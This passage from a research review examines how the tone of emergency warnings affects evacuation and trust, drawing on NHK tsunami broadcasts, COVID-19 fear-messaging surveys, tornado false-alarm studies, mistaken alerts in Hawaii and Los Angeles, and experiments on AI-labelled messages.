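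NHK's announcers were following a policy of staying calm. In an interview a few weeks after the disaster, NHK's news director, Noriyuki Oogi, argued that a calm manner was the best way to deliver accurate information, and that an anchor shouting "get out now" would be "fearmongering" (*Japan's Public Broadcaster Responds, Reports Crisis*, published by the American radio station WEKU, 2011).

About 18,000 people died in Japan's 2011 tsunami. Critics said that the broadcaster NHK had been too calm and that some people had taken its warnings less seriously as a result, according to Reuters' *Here’s How Japan Just Avoided a Repeat of Its 2011 Tsunami Tragedy* (2016). Asahi Shimbun's *NHK to again rethink wording used in tsunami warnings* (2012) links the softer wording to additional deaths.

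The evidence for that link is weak. Fukumoto (2023), in *A Study on Tsunami Evacuation Newscaster Comments in Broadcasts*, cites a government survey in the three worst-hit prefectures, in which 17% of those who had heard a tsunami warning thought they didn't need to evacuate. A sharper voice might not have persuaded them otherwise.

Many people never heard NHK's announcers. The earthquake cut power across Iwate Prefecture, for example. FDMA's *災害情報等の伝達*, a report by Japan's fire and disaster agency, gives figures on where 369 survivors heard the major tsunami warning, the highest level. Municipal loudspeakers reached 52% of them, radio 17% and television 7%. These figures exclude the people who died, who may have heard less.

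Some of the content was also reassuring. Between calls to evacuate, the announcers reported that the first waves measured 50 centimeters at one port and 20 at another. These figures were accurate, but waves elsewhere later reached 30 meters. A listener could easily have concluded that the tsunami was small, probably even if the announcers had shouted the figures.

### Commands from Oarai's loudspeakers

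That day, loudspeakers in the coastal town of Oarai told residents *hinan seyo*, a blunt command to evacuate, instead of the usual *hinan shite kudasai*, "please evacuate". Fukumoto reports that the city of Ishinomaki and the town of Onagawa also used commands, such as *nigero!* ("run!"), and that broadcasters studied these examples afterward.

This change of tone is easy to see in written Japanese. Chiba Prefecture's *広報文例*, a set of sample loudspeaker scripts, includes a polite and a commanding version of the major tsunami warning. Both begin by naming the town office and giving the time of the warning. The polite one then describes the expected wave and asks people to evacuate, while the commanding one drops the polite verb endings and immediately orders them to leave "with the greatest urgency". Officials normally address the public politely, so listeners can also tell from a command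 that something unusual is happening.

The death tolls can't show whether commands worked better. Ishinomaki used them and lost more people than any other municipality, but it also faced a far more destructive tsunami than Oarai did. A fair comparison would need towns with similar waves and terrain but different announcements.

### How NHK changed its calls

In November 2011, eight months after the disaster, NHK had its announcers adopt a stronger voice and wrote more forceful wording into their scripts. The new lines included "A tsunami is coming" and "Run right now to the highest place you can". Announcers were also to tell people never to stop or turn back, and to urge those around them to run too.

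Many of these calls end in *koto*, as in *ima sugu nigeru koto*, roughly "you must get away right now". Nakamaru and Nakayama (2024) explain in *Prompt Report on “A New Approach to Announcements for Saving Lives”* that this ending implies a command without using the imperative form. The *koto* form is firmer than "please run" but less blunt than Oarai's order.

NHK first used its new approach on December 7, 2012, after another earthquake off the northeast coast. Announcers told people to remember the Great East Japan Earthquake, as the 2011 disaster is known in Japan. Survivors complained that this was painful to hear. According to Asahi Shimbun, an NHK managing director replied that the broadcaster would keep using strong words but reconsider which ones. Survivors objected to the reminder itself, so a quieter voice might not have helped much.

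The reminder can also be falsely reassuring in regions that escaped the earlier disaster. Fukumoto describes interviews with coastal residents of Shizuoka, southwest of Tokyo. One view was that the phrase reminded people that Shizuoka had escaped damage in 2011.

Kobayashi and colleagues took their recordings from the tsunami warning of November 22, 2016, which followed a magnitude 7.4 earthquake. NHK's announcers urgently repeated that a tsunami was coming, and Reuters reports that red messages on the screen read "Tsunami! Run!" Lines of cars drove into the hills. The waves were much smaller than those of 2011.

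The new voice may not be why people left, because much else had changed. The city of Iwaki, which lost about 460 residents in 2011, now sent warnings to every mobile phone in the area. Many places on the coast had also dropped complicated plans that assigned people to particular shelters, some of which had flooded in 2011. An Iwaki official said the city now basically told people to stay away from the sea and go as high as possible. Either change could have saved lives even if NHK's announcers had stayed calm.

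### "Get away right now"

At 4:10 p.m. on January 1, 2024, a magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck the Noto Peninsula, in Ishikawa Prefecture on the Sea of Japan. NHK's announcer, Izumi Yamauchi, spoke calmly for the first few minutes, but when the tsunami warning came, she called on people to get away right now, almost shouting. AFP's *Major Japan quake triggers tsunami waves, residents told to run* quotes an alarmed NHK presenter telling people that their homes and belongings were precious to them, but that their lives mattered more.

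The change in the announcer's voice may have been as important as its loudness. Viewers who had just heard the same person speak calmly could tell that the situation had become more dangerous. If an announcer shouts from the start, viewers have no calmer voice to compare it with and may assume the announcer always speaks that way. An AI speaker could make the same change when an official warning arrives, provided that its ordinary voice is calm enough for people to hear the difference.

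NHK's announcers had prepared for this in a 2017 study session at the Acoustic Research Institute of Japan, described in FRIDAY DIGITAL's *Izumi Yamauchi’s announcement during the disaster that went from criticism to praise*. About ten announcers discussed how to get people to stand up from their heated tables and leave. They read news in a normal voice and an excited one, then compared pictures of the sound. Hajime Suzuki of the institute explained that a higher pitch conveys urgency, but words become hard to make out if it goes too high. The announcers therefore practiced raising their pitch gradually and stressing the most important facts, such as what was coming, when and where. This fits the laboratory finding that a voice can sound urgent without being hurried.

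But an urgent tone doesn't make up for missing information. Nakamaru and Nakayama found that NHK did not sufficiently explain that tsunamis arrive quickly on the Sea of Japan coast. According to AFP, waves of at least 1.2 meters reached the port of Wajima only about ten minutes after the strongest shock, so people there had very little time to listen to broadcasts.

People who didn't speak Japanese got less information. Takebe, a linguist who compared NHK's tsunami warnings from 2010 to 2024, describes an April 2024 broadcast that displayed "EVACUATE!" in English at the top of the screen. The announcer was telling people in Japanese to go to higher ground, but the English caption left this out. Those who could read only the caption got the alarm without the efficacy information, unless they noticed the instruction at the bottom of the screen for finding other languages.

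### What the public thought of the call

Some people posted online that Yamauchi's call was too scary or too emotional. Suzuki then posted an explanation of the 2017 session and the reasons for putting some emotion into the voice. FRIDAY DIGITAL reports that criticism quickly turned to praise as the post spread. The recording hadn't changed, so opinions seem to have depended partly on whether people knew why the announcer sounded that way.

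In February 2024 NHK surveyed people across Japan about the call. Nakajima (2024), in *How the Evacuation Announcement "Imasugu nigeru koto!"*, reports that more than 90% received it positively. Nearly one in four said NHK could use such expressions but should not overuse them. Nearly 80% thought *nigete* ("get away") conveyed imminent danger better than the more formal *hinan* ("evacuate"), the word NHK had mostly used in 2011.

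This is good evidence that the public will tolerate an urgent voice in an extreme emergency, but weak evidence that the voice gets people to leave. Most people in a national sample were far from the danger on January 1 and could approve of the call without acting on it. By February they also knew that the disaster had been serious, and they might have found the same voice excessive if no tsunami had come.

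An earlier national survey of 2,437 people gave a very different impression. Respondents could choose more than one kind of announcement that would make them think of evacuating. According to Fukumoto, 67.1% chose one that named familiar places in detail, and 61.4% chose "Evacuate immediately". Only 13.4% chose a reminder of a past disaster and 11.4% a commanding tone.

The 11.4% and the 90% don't directly contradict each other, and neither measures compliance. The first group imagined what would move them, and few people like to think they respond to orders. The second group judged a call that NHK had used in a real disaster, and people can approve of a call without thinking they would obey it.

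### Which phrases coastal residents preferred

Fukumoto, who had worked as a television announcer for 13 years, recorded a 37-second tsunami call in an urgent voice. In August 2022, 958 people in flood-prone parts of Wakayama, Kobe and Osaka heard it twice online and rated 13 of its phrases, with 5 as the best score. The table gives the range of average ratings across the three cities for some of the phrases.

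| Phrase | Average rating |
|---|---|
| "Please evacuate right now" | 4.1 to 4.2 |
| "Without hesitating" | 4.1 to 4.2 |
| "To protect your life" | 4.1 |
| "Please run right now" | 4.1 |
| "Hurry and run! Evacuate at once!" (the newer, commanding style) | 4.0 |
| "A giant tsunami on the scale of the Great East Japan Earthquake is coming" | 3.8 to 3.9 |
| "Major tsunami warning" | 3.8 to 3.9 |
| "Tsunami evacuation tower" | 3.3 to 3.5 |

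Fukumoto's ranking of 13 phrases supports the conclusion that residents preferred simple, polite instructions, but Fukumoto goes too far in saying they rated the commanding phrase poorly. That phrase averaged about 4 out of 5, roughly a tenth of a point below the highest-rated phrases, and came fifth by share of top ratings.

None of the three cities had a tsunami evacuation tower, which probably explains why the phrase telling people to use one came last. The river town could make a similar mistake if its AI speaker copied instructions from another county's alert.

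The survey can't show whether an urgent voice is better than a calm one, because everyone heard the same urgent recording. The phrases also came in a fixed order, and the lowest-rated ones were in the middle, where people may have been paying less attention. Fukumoto acknowledges this, and also notes that a survey differs from a real emergency.

People who had lived through a tsunami evacuation were more favorable to one of the harsher phrases, the comparison with the 2011 tsunami. Fukumoto and Kondo (2022), in *Study on Tsunami Evacuation Announcement after the Great East Japan Earthquake*, interviewed ten people who had fled in 2011, and all ten approved of both the comparison and "Please run right now". The sample is too small to generalize from and includes only survivors, but their answers suggest that experience affects how people react to a frightening comparison.

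Researchers have started to use AI to review such phrases. In *A Study on the Methodology of “Calling Comment” for Tsunami Evacuation*, Kondo, Iwamoto and Fukumoto tested whether the "collective knowledge" of generative AI could help improve announcers' calls. A model might spot an unclear word or a missing destination, but it is poorly suited to predicting which call will get more people to evacuate, because the human research it could draw on mostly measures opinions.

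### Who left in Ishikawa, and why

University researchers and NHK reporters interviewed 258 residents of Ishikawa in February and March about what they did on January 1 (Ishibashi, Yasumoto and colleagues, 2024, *Tsunami Evacuation in the 2024 Noto Peninsula Earthquake*). Of these residents, 52% said they had left immediately because of the tsunami risk, and another 7% said they had left later as a precaution.

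This was a much larger share than after the 2007 Noto earthquake. Ishibashi and colleagues cite a study of that earthquake in which about 60% of respondents thought of a tsunami but only about 20% evacuated. NHK's new voice is one possible reason for the increase, but between the two earthquakes people had also seen the 2011 disaster and felt years of frequent tremors, including a magnitude 6.5 earthquake in May 2023.

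The evacuees gave television little credit for their decision to leave. Of the 153 people who left, 71% cited the strong shaking as a reason, but only about 10 to 12% cited each of the reasons involving television, such as hearing an announcer call for evacuation. NHK reporters did some of the interviewing, which would more likely have inflated the television figures than reduced them.

The timing also limits how many departures the broadcast could have caused. About half of the evacuees (78 of 153) left within five minutes of the earthquake, and the major tsunami warning for Noto came 12 minutes after it. Naoya Sekiya, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Tokyo's *Communication in time of disaster* (2024) that most people who fled started when they felt the tremors, before they would have heard NHK's warning. Yamauchi's voice can't have caused those departures, although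 it may have encouraged people to keep going or persuaded some who were still at home.

Television may have had more influence than the 10 to 12% suggests, because people pass warnings on. NHK's scripts ask people to warn others for this reason. Among the evacuees, 27% gave a family suggestion as a reason for leaving, and 26% gave neighbors' calls. A grandmother who left because her son told her to would not have mentioned television, even if he had just heard the warning on NHK. Damage to power and communications may also have kept some people from hearing the broadcast.

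The holiday made it easier to leave. Many relatives were visiting for New Year's Day, and 20% of evacuees fled with them. In 2011 some people had delayed leaving to collect or wait for their families, but few did so in 2024. Ishibashi and colleagues consider this largely luck.

People also had somewhere to go, since 56% of evacuees went to nearby high ground. A few mentioned drills or an agreement with neighbors to head uphill. Practice may also have helped people who didn't mention it, because someone who has walked a route several times may take it without remembering why.

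People also left areas where the risk was not high. Of the 135 whose addresses were outside the mapped flood zone, 73 evacuated because of the tsunami, as did 15 of the 21 inside it. An extremely urgent broadcast could contribute to this kind of overresponse, but so could violent shaking. A few people walking uphill unnecessarily is a minor problem when the first wave may be minutes away.

The researchers surveyed people they could reach, mostly at shelters, so the 59% is not an estimate for the whole peninsula. More than half of the respondents were 70 or older. The survey is much better evidence of what prompted these survivors to leave than of how much effect any one prompt had.

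### Evacuation after the 2026 warning

On April 20, 2026, a magnitude 7.4 earthquake off Iwate led to a tsunami warning, one level below a major warning, with a forecast of waves up to 3 meters. Japan's Cabinet Office surveyed coastal residents online the following month (*令和８年４月20日に発生した岩手県三陸沖を震源とする地震に関する住民調査について*, 2026). Of the 464 who said they had been in a mapped flood zone, only 26% evacuated.

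| Reason for leaving | Noto, 2024 (153 evacuees) | Off Iwate, 2026 (121 evacuees) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong shaking | 71% | 40% |
| Memory of the 2011 tsunami | 23% | 21% |
| Family said to leave | 27% | 12% |
| Calls to evacuate on television (2026: television or radio) | About 10 to 12% | 19% |

In 2026, the most common reason evacuees gave was hearing the official tsunami warning or advisory (61%). The surveys used different methods and lists of reasons, so small differences in the table mean little. But the much lower figure for shaking suggests that messages matter more when the shaking gives people less reason to leave.

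Of the 250 people who thought the 3-meter forecast was serious, only 76 evacuated. The most common reasons for staying were that the predicted waves were low and that people didn't expect the tsunami to reach them. More than a fifth of those who stayed said it was only a tsunami warning, not a major one. People evidently pay attention to a warning's level, so announcers who used their most urgent voice at every level would make the levels harder to tell apart.

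Distance and traffic mattered too. Seventy percent of the evacuees went by car, most often because the refuge was far away, and about half of those drivers met congestion. A more urgent call could not have changed the distance and might have worsened the congestion by putting more cars on the road.

Afterward, 30% of those surveyed agreed that television and radio had caused too much alarm about a tsunami that turned out to be small, but 68% agreed that they should evacuate at the next warning. People can dislike how a warning sounded and still intend to obey the next one. Liking a broadcast, such as Yamauchi's call, also doesn't mean that someone acted on it.

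### What differs in a river flood

A resident of the river town would feel no earthquake, so the alert may be the only sign of danger. Its wording and voice could therefore matter more than NHK's did in Noto, but there is little evidence from real floods. Sugai cites an NHK survey on the 2015 floods in eastern Japan that asked people what had made them think of evacuating. Urging from friends or family was the most common reason, at 41%, followed by official evacuation notices at 29%. Calls on television and radio were the least common of the reasons listed, at 6%.

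A familiar voice may be more convincing than a broadcaster's. When a typhoon threatened the riverside town of Sakai in 2019, the mayor personally read the evacuation order over the loudspeakers. Volunteer firefighters drove around with microphones, announcing that they would soon be leaving too. The Cabinet Office's *切迫感を伝えるための工夫* reports that 66% of residents under the order, about 5,900 people, took some evacuation action, and credits the mayor's voice with convincing many of them that the danger was real.

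There was no similar town with a recorded voice for comparison, and Sakai had also posted pictures of the rising river and had been preparing residents since a flood in 2015. But the explanation is plausible, because people know that a mayor doesn't normally interrupt their evening. The firefighters' announcement conveyed a fact as well as a tone, since people who are about to flee probably believe the danger is real. An AI could imitate the urgency of either voice, but it could not truthfully say it was about to flee.

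### American warnings of certain death

American officials have sometimes gone further than NHK by telling people they will die if they stay. Before Hurricane Ike reached Texas in September 2008, the National Weather Service warned that people who ignored evacuation orders and stayed in one- or two-story houses on parts of the coast faced "certain death". In October 2024, as Hurricane Milton approached Florida, Tampa's mayor, Jane Castor, told people in evacuation zones that they would die if they stayed.

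These warnings differ from "Get away right now" in content as well as intensity, because they make a prediction that can turn out to be wrong. Thousands of people stayed in Galveston during Ike and survived. Milton came ashore south of Tampa Bay, and the feared storm surge did not reach Tampa. People who stayed and survived have a personal reason to doubt the next prediction of certain death, but an order to leave can still have been sensible even if the water never reached them.

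The number of people who left before either storm can't show what the phrase contributed, because residents also had evacuation orders, forecasts and pictures of an enormous storm, and many people around Tampa Bay had seen Hurricane Helene flood their neighborhoods two weeks before Milton. The experiments on fear appeals also give no reason to expect much from the word "death". The river town's fullest alert already warns of water "deep enough to drown people in their homes", which is just as serious and, unlike a prediction of certain death, remains true if someone survives.

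## Surveys of fear, compliance and trust over months and repeated alerts

The river town will probably flood again, so the county has to think about its next warning as well as tonight's. A message that gets people out of bed now could leave them too weary or skeptical to listen next time. Evidence on this comes mainly from surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments gave the same people similar instructions for months, and from parts of the United States that receive enough tornado warnings for researchers to compare areas with more and fewer false alarms.

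### Fear and efficacy in the first months of COVID-19

*Functional Fear Predicts Public Health Compliance in the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Harper, Satchell and colleagues, 2020) describes an online survey from late March 2020, days after Britain's first lockdown began. Most of the 324 respondents were in Britain. Respondents who were more afraid of the virus reported larger changes in their behavior. The correlation was 0.31, so fear accounted for about 10% of the variation. Political views and moral values accounted for very little.

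The measure of behavior covered seven changes, including hand washing and social distancing, but also stockpiling food and medicine. Stockpiling would have raised a person's score, although no government was asking for it. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect behavior that officials worry fear will cause.

Jørgensen, Bor and Petersen (2021), in *Compliance without fear*, used a much larger set of surveys, covering 26,508 people in eight Western democracies between March and May 2020. They too found that people who felt more threatened did more to protect themselves. They also asked whether people felt able to protect themselves, which Harper and colleagues did not. People who felt capable complied more, and fear made little difference to how much they complied.

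This is the reverse of Witte's model and of Peters and colleagues' review, in which threat has the most effect on people who feel capable. Nearly everyone knew about the virus by then, so perhaps people who felt capable were already doing most of what the authorities asked, and more fear could change little. A family asleep beside a rising river doesn't yet know about the danger, so the county still has to tell them about the threat, even if they have a car and know the road.

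In Aarhus University's *New COVID-19 Research* (2021), Petersen, one of the researchers, argued more broadly that decision-makers often worry that people will panic, but that the data show they needn't. The disaster records also support this, but a survey about handshakes and keeping one's distance is a weak test of panic.

### What changed as the months went by

Fear seems to have influenced behavior less over time. Seyd's *Coronavirus restrictions* describes seven rounds of surveys in Austria, Britain and Germany between April 2020 and February 2021. In Austria, the link between fear and compliance strengthened until June 2020, then weakened until December. Contrary to Seyd's expectation, trust in government did not gain influence as fear lost it. Trust was strongly linked to compliance only among people who were not very afraid.

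The evidence on trust is mixed. Jørgensen and colleagues found that trust had surprisingly little to do with compliance in the first wave. But the survey *Protective behavior during the second wave of the COVID-19 pandemic in Denmark* found that people with more trust in institutions were more willing to comply, and that their willingness depended less on feeling personally threatened. This may be because people would have followed almost anyone's instructions in the first weeks and became more selective later.

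Bjørkheim, Hystad and Sætrevik (2026), in *Relationship between perceived risk and compliance with infection control measures*, followed 2,190 Norwegians through four surveys between March and November 2020. They separated lasting differences between people from changes within each person, so they could test, for example, whether someone who felt more at risk than usual in June then complied more than usual in late summer. They found no such effect between any two surveys. In November, people who felt more at risk than usual reported slightly less compliance, perhaps because they were tired of the rules or thought infection was inevitable.

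This design is stronger than a single survey, but it may still have missed an effect. Average compliance never fell below 4.3 on a five-point scale, which left little room for it to rise. The researchers measured compliance with one question, about whether people did their best to follow official advice, and few people like to say they didn't. They asked about perceived risk rather than fear. The surveys were also two or three months apart, so they could not have detected a fright that changed someone's behavior for a week.

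### What these surveys can't show

Bjørkheim and colleagues cite a review in which more than 95% of studies on risk awareness and COVID-19 surveyed people only once. Suppose a survey like that found that the most frightened residents east of Mill Road were also the most likely to have packed a bag. Fear may have led them to pack, packing may have made the flood feel real, or living closest to the water may explain both. Surveying the same people repeatedly helps show which came first, but it doesn't rule out another cause, such as a rise in infections that makes people both more afraid and more careful.

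These surveys are also of limited use for choosing a tone because none of them compared messages. They measured fear of a virus, which people could have got from the news, a sick relative or an empty street, and a more frightening tone from an official might not have added to it. The large pandemic experiments that did vary the wording found that it could change how anxious or defiant people felt without changing what they intended to do.

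People who comply may also resent the rules. Kehr, Bakaç and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Death-Anxiety-Induced Fear of COVID-19*, surveyed 313 people in New York City. Those with more anxiety about death were more afraid of the virus and complied more with the regulations, but were no more accepting of them. A county ordering a one-night evacuation may not care whether people accept the order as long as they leave, but it would care if it had to keep them out of their homes for a month.

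### The British dispute over frightening messages

Behavioral scientists advising the UK government finished *Options for increasing adherence to social distancing measures, 22 March 2020* (2020) the day before Britain's lockdown. The paper warned that many people did not feel threatened enough, perhaps because the death rate in their age group was low. It recommended using "hard-hitting emotional messaging" to increase the sense of personal threat among the complacent.

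In the next, less famous sentence, the advisers wrote that such messages must also make clear what people can do to reduce the threat if they are to be effective, citing a review by Peters and colleagues. They also rated each option for side effects. They expected good ones from clear guidance, appeals to protect others and positive messages about precautions, but wrote that the side effects of raising people's sense of personal threat "could be negative". Their first recommendation, which did not involve fear, was that the official guidance should tell people to do things rather than to "try to" do them.

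Critics saw the paper as evidence that the government had deliberately frightened its citizens. In January 2021 Gary Sidley, a retired clinical psychologist, and a group of other psychologists and therapists complained to the British Psychological Society. They objected to the use of fear and shame on people who had not consented and often did not notice. The society's ethics committee replied that psychologists who had advised the government had acted responsibly.

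The argument revived in 2023, when newspapers published messages in which Matt Hancock, the former health secretary, talked about frightening "the pants off everyone" with news of a new variant. Several of the scientific advisers defended themselves in the medical journal BMJ with an article titled *The UK government's attempt to frighten people into covid protective behaviours was at odds with its scientific advice*.

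The advisers describe their paper correctly, since it made empowerment a condition. But they also recommended raising fear, and they rated the public acceptability of doing so as "high" after what they called a rapid assessment. They might have foreseen that a government would find it much easier to make a frightening advertisement than to help people who couldn't afford to stay home. An AI with similar instructions could go wrong in the same way, because it can write a hard-hitting alert in a second but can't truthfully offer people a ride if the county has no buses.

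Whether a government may frighten people without their consent is an ethical question, and surveys of compliance can't settle it.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has mostly criticized the "Stay At Home" campaign's effect on people who needed medical care. According to the Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, the campaign was effective at maximizing compliance in the first lockdown, but its simplicity risked discouraging people from leaving home for treatment. According to The Independent's *Government’s ‘stay at home’ messaging may have cost thousands of lives* (2026), a later Inquiry report concluded that the message deterred people from seeking care even for heart attacks, because it suggested that "healthcare was closed". Some people also stayed away because they feared catching the virus in a hospital or being a burden.

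So people can comply too well. A gentler tone might have reduced some of the fear, but the slogan would still have left out an important exception. The river town has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the county tells people west of Mill Road to stay inside, it should add that anyone who needs an ambulance can still call one.

The Inquiry also found that allegations of rule-breaking by ministers and their advisers undermined public confidence, and no choice of tone could have prevented that. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026) acknowledges that the previous government failed to provide clear public health messaging. The current government promises to publish scientific advice in future emergencies where it can, but may withhold some if releasing it could cause harm.

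### Candor about a vaccine's drawbacks

Withholding bad news may increase compliance at first but reduce trust in the sender later. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, tested this with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some read vague, reassuring information about a vaccine, while others read specific information that was either favorable or unfavorable.

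People who read about the drawbacks were less willing to be vaccinated but trusted the health authorities more. The vague version did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it left them with less trust and more belief in conspiracy theories. Petersen argues in Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* that people who hesitate for a stated reason can still be persuaded, because the authorities can discuss that reason with them.

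That seems right for a vaccine, which people can take next month. In a flood there may be no time for the second conversation, so the immediate loss of compliance would matter more. The experiment also changed both the message's content and how reassuring it was, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a soothing tone and is better evidence against vagueness.

A two-stage experiment comes closer to the county's situation, in which people hear a forecast and then see what happens. In December 2020, Stedtnitz and colleagues told 2,165 people how effective and safe an imaginary vaccine was expected to be. Some saw only an estimate, and others also saw a range. Stating the range did not make people less willing to take the vaccine. When the results were later worse than expected but still within the range, people who had seen the range kept more of their confidence.

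For the river town, this suggests a message like "The water may not reach every street, but we can't tell which ones will stay dry. Leave now." The instruction is as firm as before, and a family that comes home to a dry house has less reason to feel misled. This wording would take up more than a quarter of a 360-character alert, so the county might put the first sentence on the radio instead.

Admitting uncertainty helps only if the uncertainty is real. In a 2026 experiment, people read a revised vaccine statement from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that raised doubts unsupported by the evidence. Reading it reduced their trust in the agency, according to LISAvienna, an Austrian life sciences organization. CIDRAP's *Words matter* reports that the effect was similar regardless of people's politics. An AI that adds "this may not be accurate" to every answer could similarly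 reduce trust, because people couldn't tell which answers were really in doubt.

### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

Forecasters worry that people will stop responding to warnings after too many false alarms, even honest ones, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are not followed by a tornado in the area warned. Forecasters could reduce that share by warning only when they were nearly certain, but they would then miss more tornadoes.

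The strongest evidence that false alarms lead to deaths comes from Simmons and Sutter (2009). *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004, allowing for differences such as storm strength. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

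The study is hard to dismiss because it is based on real casualties. But Simmons and Sutter inferred from the death toll that people ignored warnings, without observing anyone do so, and areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways their data didn't capture. They also estimated that losing advance notice would do about as much harm as reducing false alarms would do good, so they did not conclude that forecasters should simply warn less often.

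For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim and colleagues (2019) ran four surveys with a total of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and concluded that fears of a complacent public may be exaggerated. People thought warnings were more accurate than they are. Their estimates of the local false alarm rate were unrelated to the real one, and neither the real rate nor the number of warnings in their county predicted whether they would take protective action. But people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to say they would act, perhaps because those who follow the weather closely both notice more false alarms and take warnings more seriously.

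| | Simmons and Sutter | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they compared | Tornadoes in areas with different false alarm rates | Residents of counties with different false alarm rates |
| Outcome | Deaths and injuries | What people said they do or would do |
| Result | More casualties where false alarms were common | No less protective action where false alarms were common |
| Main weakness | Did not observe how people responded | Relied on people's own reports |

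Trainor and colleagues surveyed 804 people by telephone for *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015). Like Lim and colleagues, they found that people did not know their county's false alarm rate. But people in counties with higher rates were less likely to have taken protective action, which fits Simmons and Sutter's findings. Both results can be true because someone who has taken shelter unnecessarily several times may be slower to do it again, even if they can't estimate the false alarm rate.

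There is probably some cry-wolf effect for tornadoes, but it seems too small to justify withholding a warning when the danger is real. The 2026 Japanese survey, in which most people still thought they should evacuate next time, is consistent with this. Mileti and Sorensen believed that false alarms do little harm if officials explain them afterward. The county could do this with a short message such as "The river stopped eight inches below Mill Road."

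None of the tornado studies measured how alarming the warnings sounded, and a false alarm rate measures only how often warnings were wrong, regardless of their tone. People may plausibly resent a false alarm more when someone shouted it at them, and some people in NHK's survey warned against overusing the urgent style. To test this, researchers would have to give people several false alarms in a row, some calm and some intense, and see who still responds to the next one.

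### Mistaken alerts in Hawaii and Los Angeles

At 8:07 on the morning of January 13, 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false alert that a ballistic missile was on its way. It ended with "SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL." An employee of the state's emergency agency had sent the alert during an exercise, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones.

Jones and Silver (2020), in *This Is Not a Drill*, measured distress by counting anxiety-related words in more than a million Twitter posts by people in Hawaii. These words became about 3.4% more common with every 15 minutes that the threat seemed real. Afterward, people who had expressed little anxiety before the alert used them about 2.5% more than before, whereas the most anxious group used them about 10.5% less. The drop may reflect relief, or a sense that everyday worries had shrunk. Word counts are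 a rough measure of what people feel, and some people who were sheltering with their children may not have posted anything.

Researchers at the CDC read posts from the same morning. Before the correction, people mainly tried to find out whether the alert was true and passed it on. Afterward, they raised new complaints, including that they didn't trust the authorities and hadn't known what to do. Not knowing what to do would have been just as valid a complaint if the missile had been real. The alert was extremely intense, but its instruction to "seek immediate shelter" gave little help to someone on a beach.

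The text sent by mistake in Los Angeles was much milder. On January 9, 2025, with several wildfires burning, the county meant to send an evacuation warning to people near a new fire on its northwestern edge, but it went to nearly 10 million people, almost everyone in the county. The text said only that there was an evacuation warning "in your area". A correction followed about 20 minutes later, but more alerts reached people by mistake over the following days.

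*Sounding the Alarm*, a report that year by Congressman Robert Garcia, attributed the first error to a technical failure that lost the boundaries of the warning area, and criticized the wording as vague. If the text had named the fire or the neighborhoods at risk, people 30 miles away could have seen at once that it was not meant for them. The tone, which was calm and official, contributed little to the fear. People were frightened because the alert warned millions of them that they might be in danger, in a week when whole neighborhoods had burned.

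Neither case gives a good measure of lasting damage to trust, because nobody had surveyed the same people just before. The head of the Los Angeles County emergency office publicly begged residents not to turn off alerts on their phones. This suggests that officials expected many to do so, but it doesn't show how many did. Residents also had reason to resent warnings that came too late. In western Altadena, where nearly all the deaths from the Eaton fire occurred, evacuation orders arrived many hours after the fire began.

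### Who switches alerts off

Someone who has switched off phone alerts will not get the next one, though they would still hear a siren they distrusted. The county will not know they missed the alert, because phones do not confirm that alerts arrive.

The best evidence on this comes from a test in October 2023, when the US government sent an alert to every compatible phone in the country and the research organization RAND surveyed more than 80,000 people within hours. RAND's *Alerting the Nation* (2024) says the aim was to find out how well the public received the test and how many people opt out of each type of alert. About 91% of adults with a working cell phone got the alert, according to The Alerting Authority, a podcast that Sutton hosts.

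The river town shouldn't expect its own alert to do as well. FEMA explains that people can turn off most kinds of phone alert, but the law doesn't let them turn off National Alerts, the kind used for the test. A resident who had turned off every alert they could would still have received the test, but would not be woken by the flood warning.

RAND's researchers found that younger and lower-income people were more likely to opt out of alerts, as they discuss in The Alerting Authority's *Do Alerts Really Work?*. People in rural areas were also less likely to receive the alert, probably partly because of poor coverage. These comparisons between groups don't show why anyone opted out. A young night-shift worker, for example, may turn alerts off to sleep but still trust the county.

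*Wireless emergency alerts*, a survey of 1,056 people after a national test in 2021, found that many poorly understood the different types of alert and how to opt out, although a substantial number trusted the system to work. Some people who opt out may therefore not realize that they have turned off flood warnings along with the alerts that annoyed them.

Softer wording would probably do little about this, because the alerts share an attention signal, and a gentle notice about a road closure wakes people as abruptly as a flood warning. The county has more control over how often it sends alerts, and to whom. If software makes it quick to write an alert for every minor hazard, the county will be tempted to send them all, and residents who turn off alerts after the third road closure won't get a flood warning on their phones.

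## Experiments in which people are told the speaker is an AI

Most of the evidence so far comes from messages that people thought a human had written or spoken. If residents of the river town knew that software had written the flood alert, they might believe it less, whatever its tone. They might also respond differently to the tone itself, for example by dismissing an AI that sounds frightened. Researchers can test both possibilities by keeping the words the same and changing only the stated author.

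### The same statement from a person or an AI

In an experiment at the University of Kansas, 447 journalism and communication students read a statement from the fictional Chunky Chocolate Company, whose customers had fallen ill after an employee tampered with its chocolate. Its stated author was either a spokesperson named Chris Smith or an AI system, and its tone was informational, sympathetic or apologetic. One of the researchers wrote every version, according to the University of Kansas' *Study finds news releases written by humans more credible than AI content*.

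Dolan (2025), in *Artificial intelligence loses out to humans in credibility during corporate crisis responses*, reports that the message's credibility averaged 4.38 on a seven-point scale with the AI label and 4.82 with the human label. On the same scale, the AI label also lowered the author's credibility by 0.29 points and the company's reputation by 0.35 points. The students noticed the differences in tone, but tone had no significant effect on any of these ratings.

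Tone could still matter in a flood. The company was responding to blame after the harm was done, and its statement didn't ask readers to protect themselves. Readers may also have thought the company was avoiding responsibility by letting software apologize.

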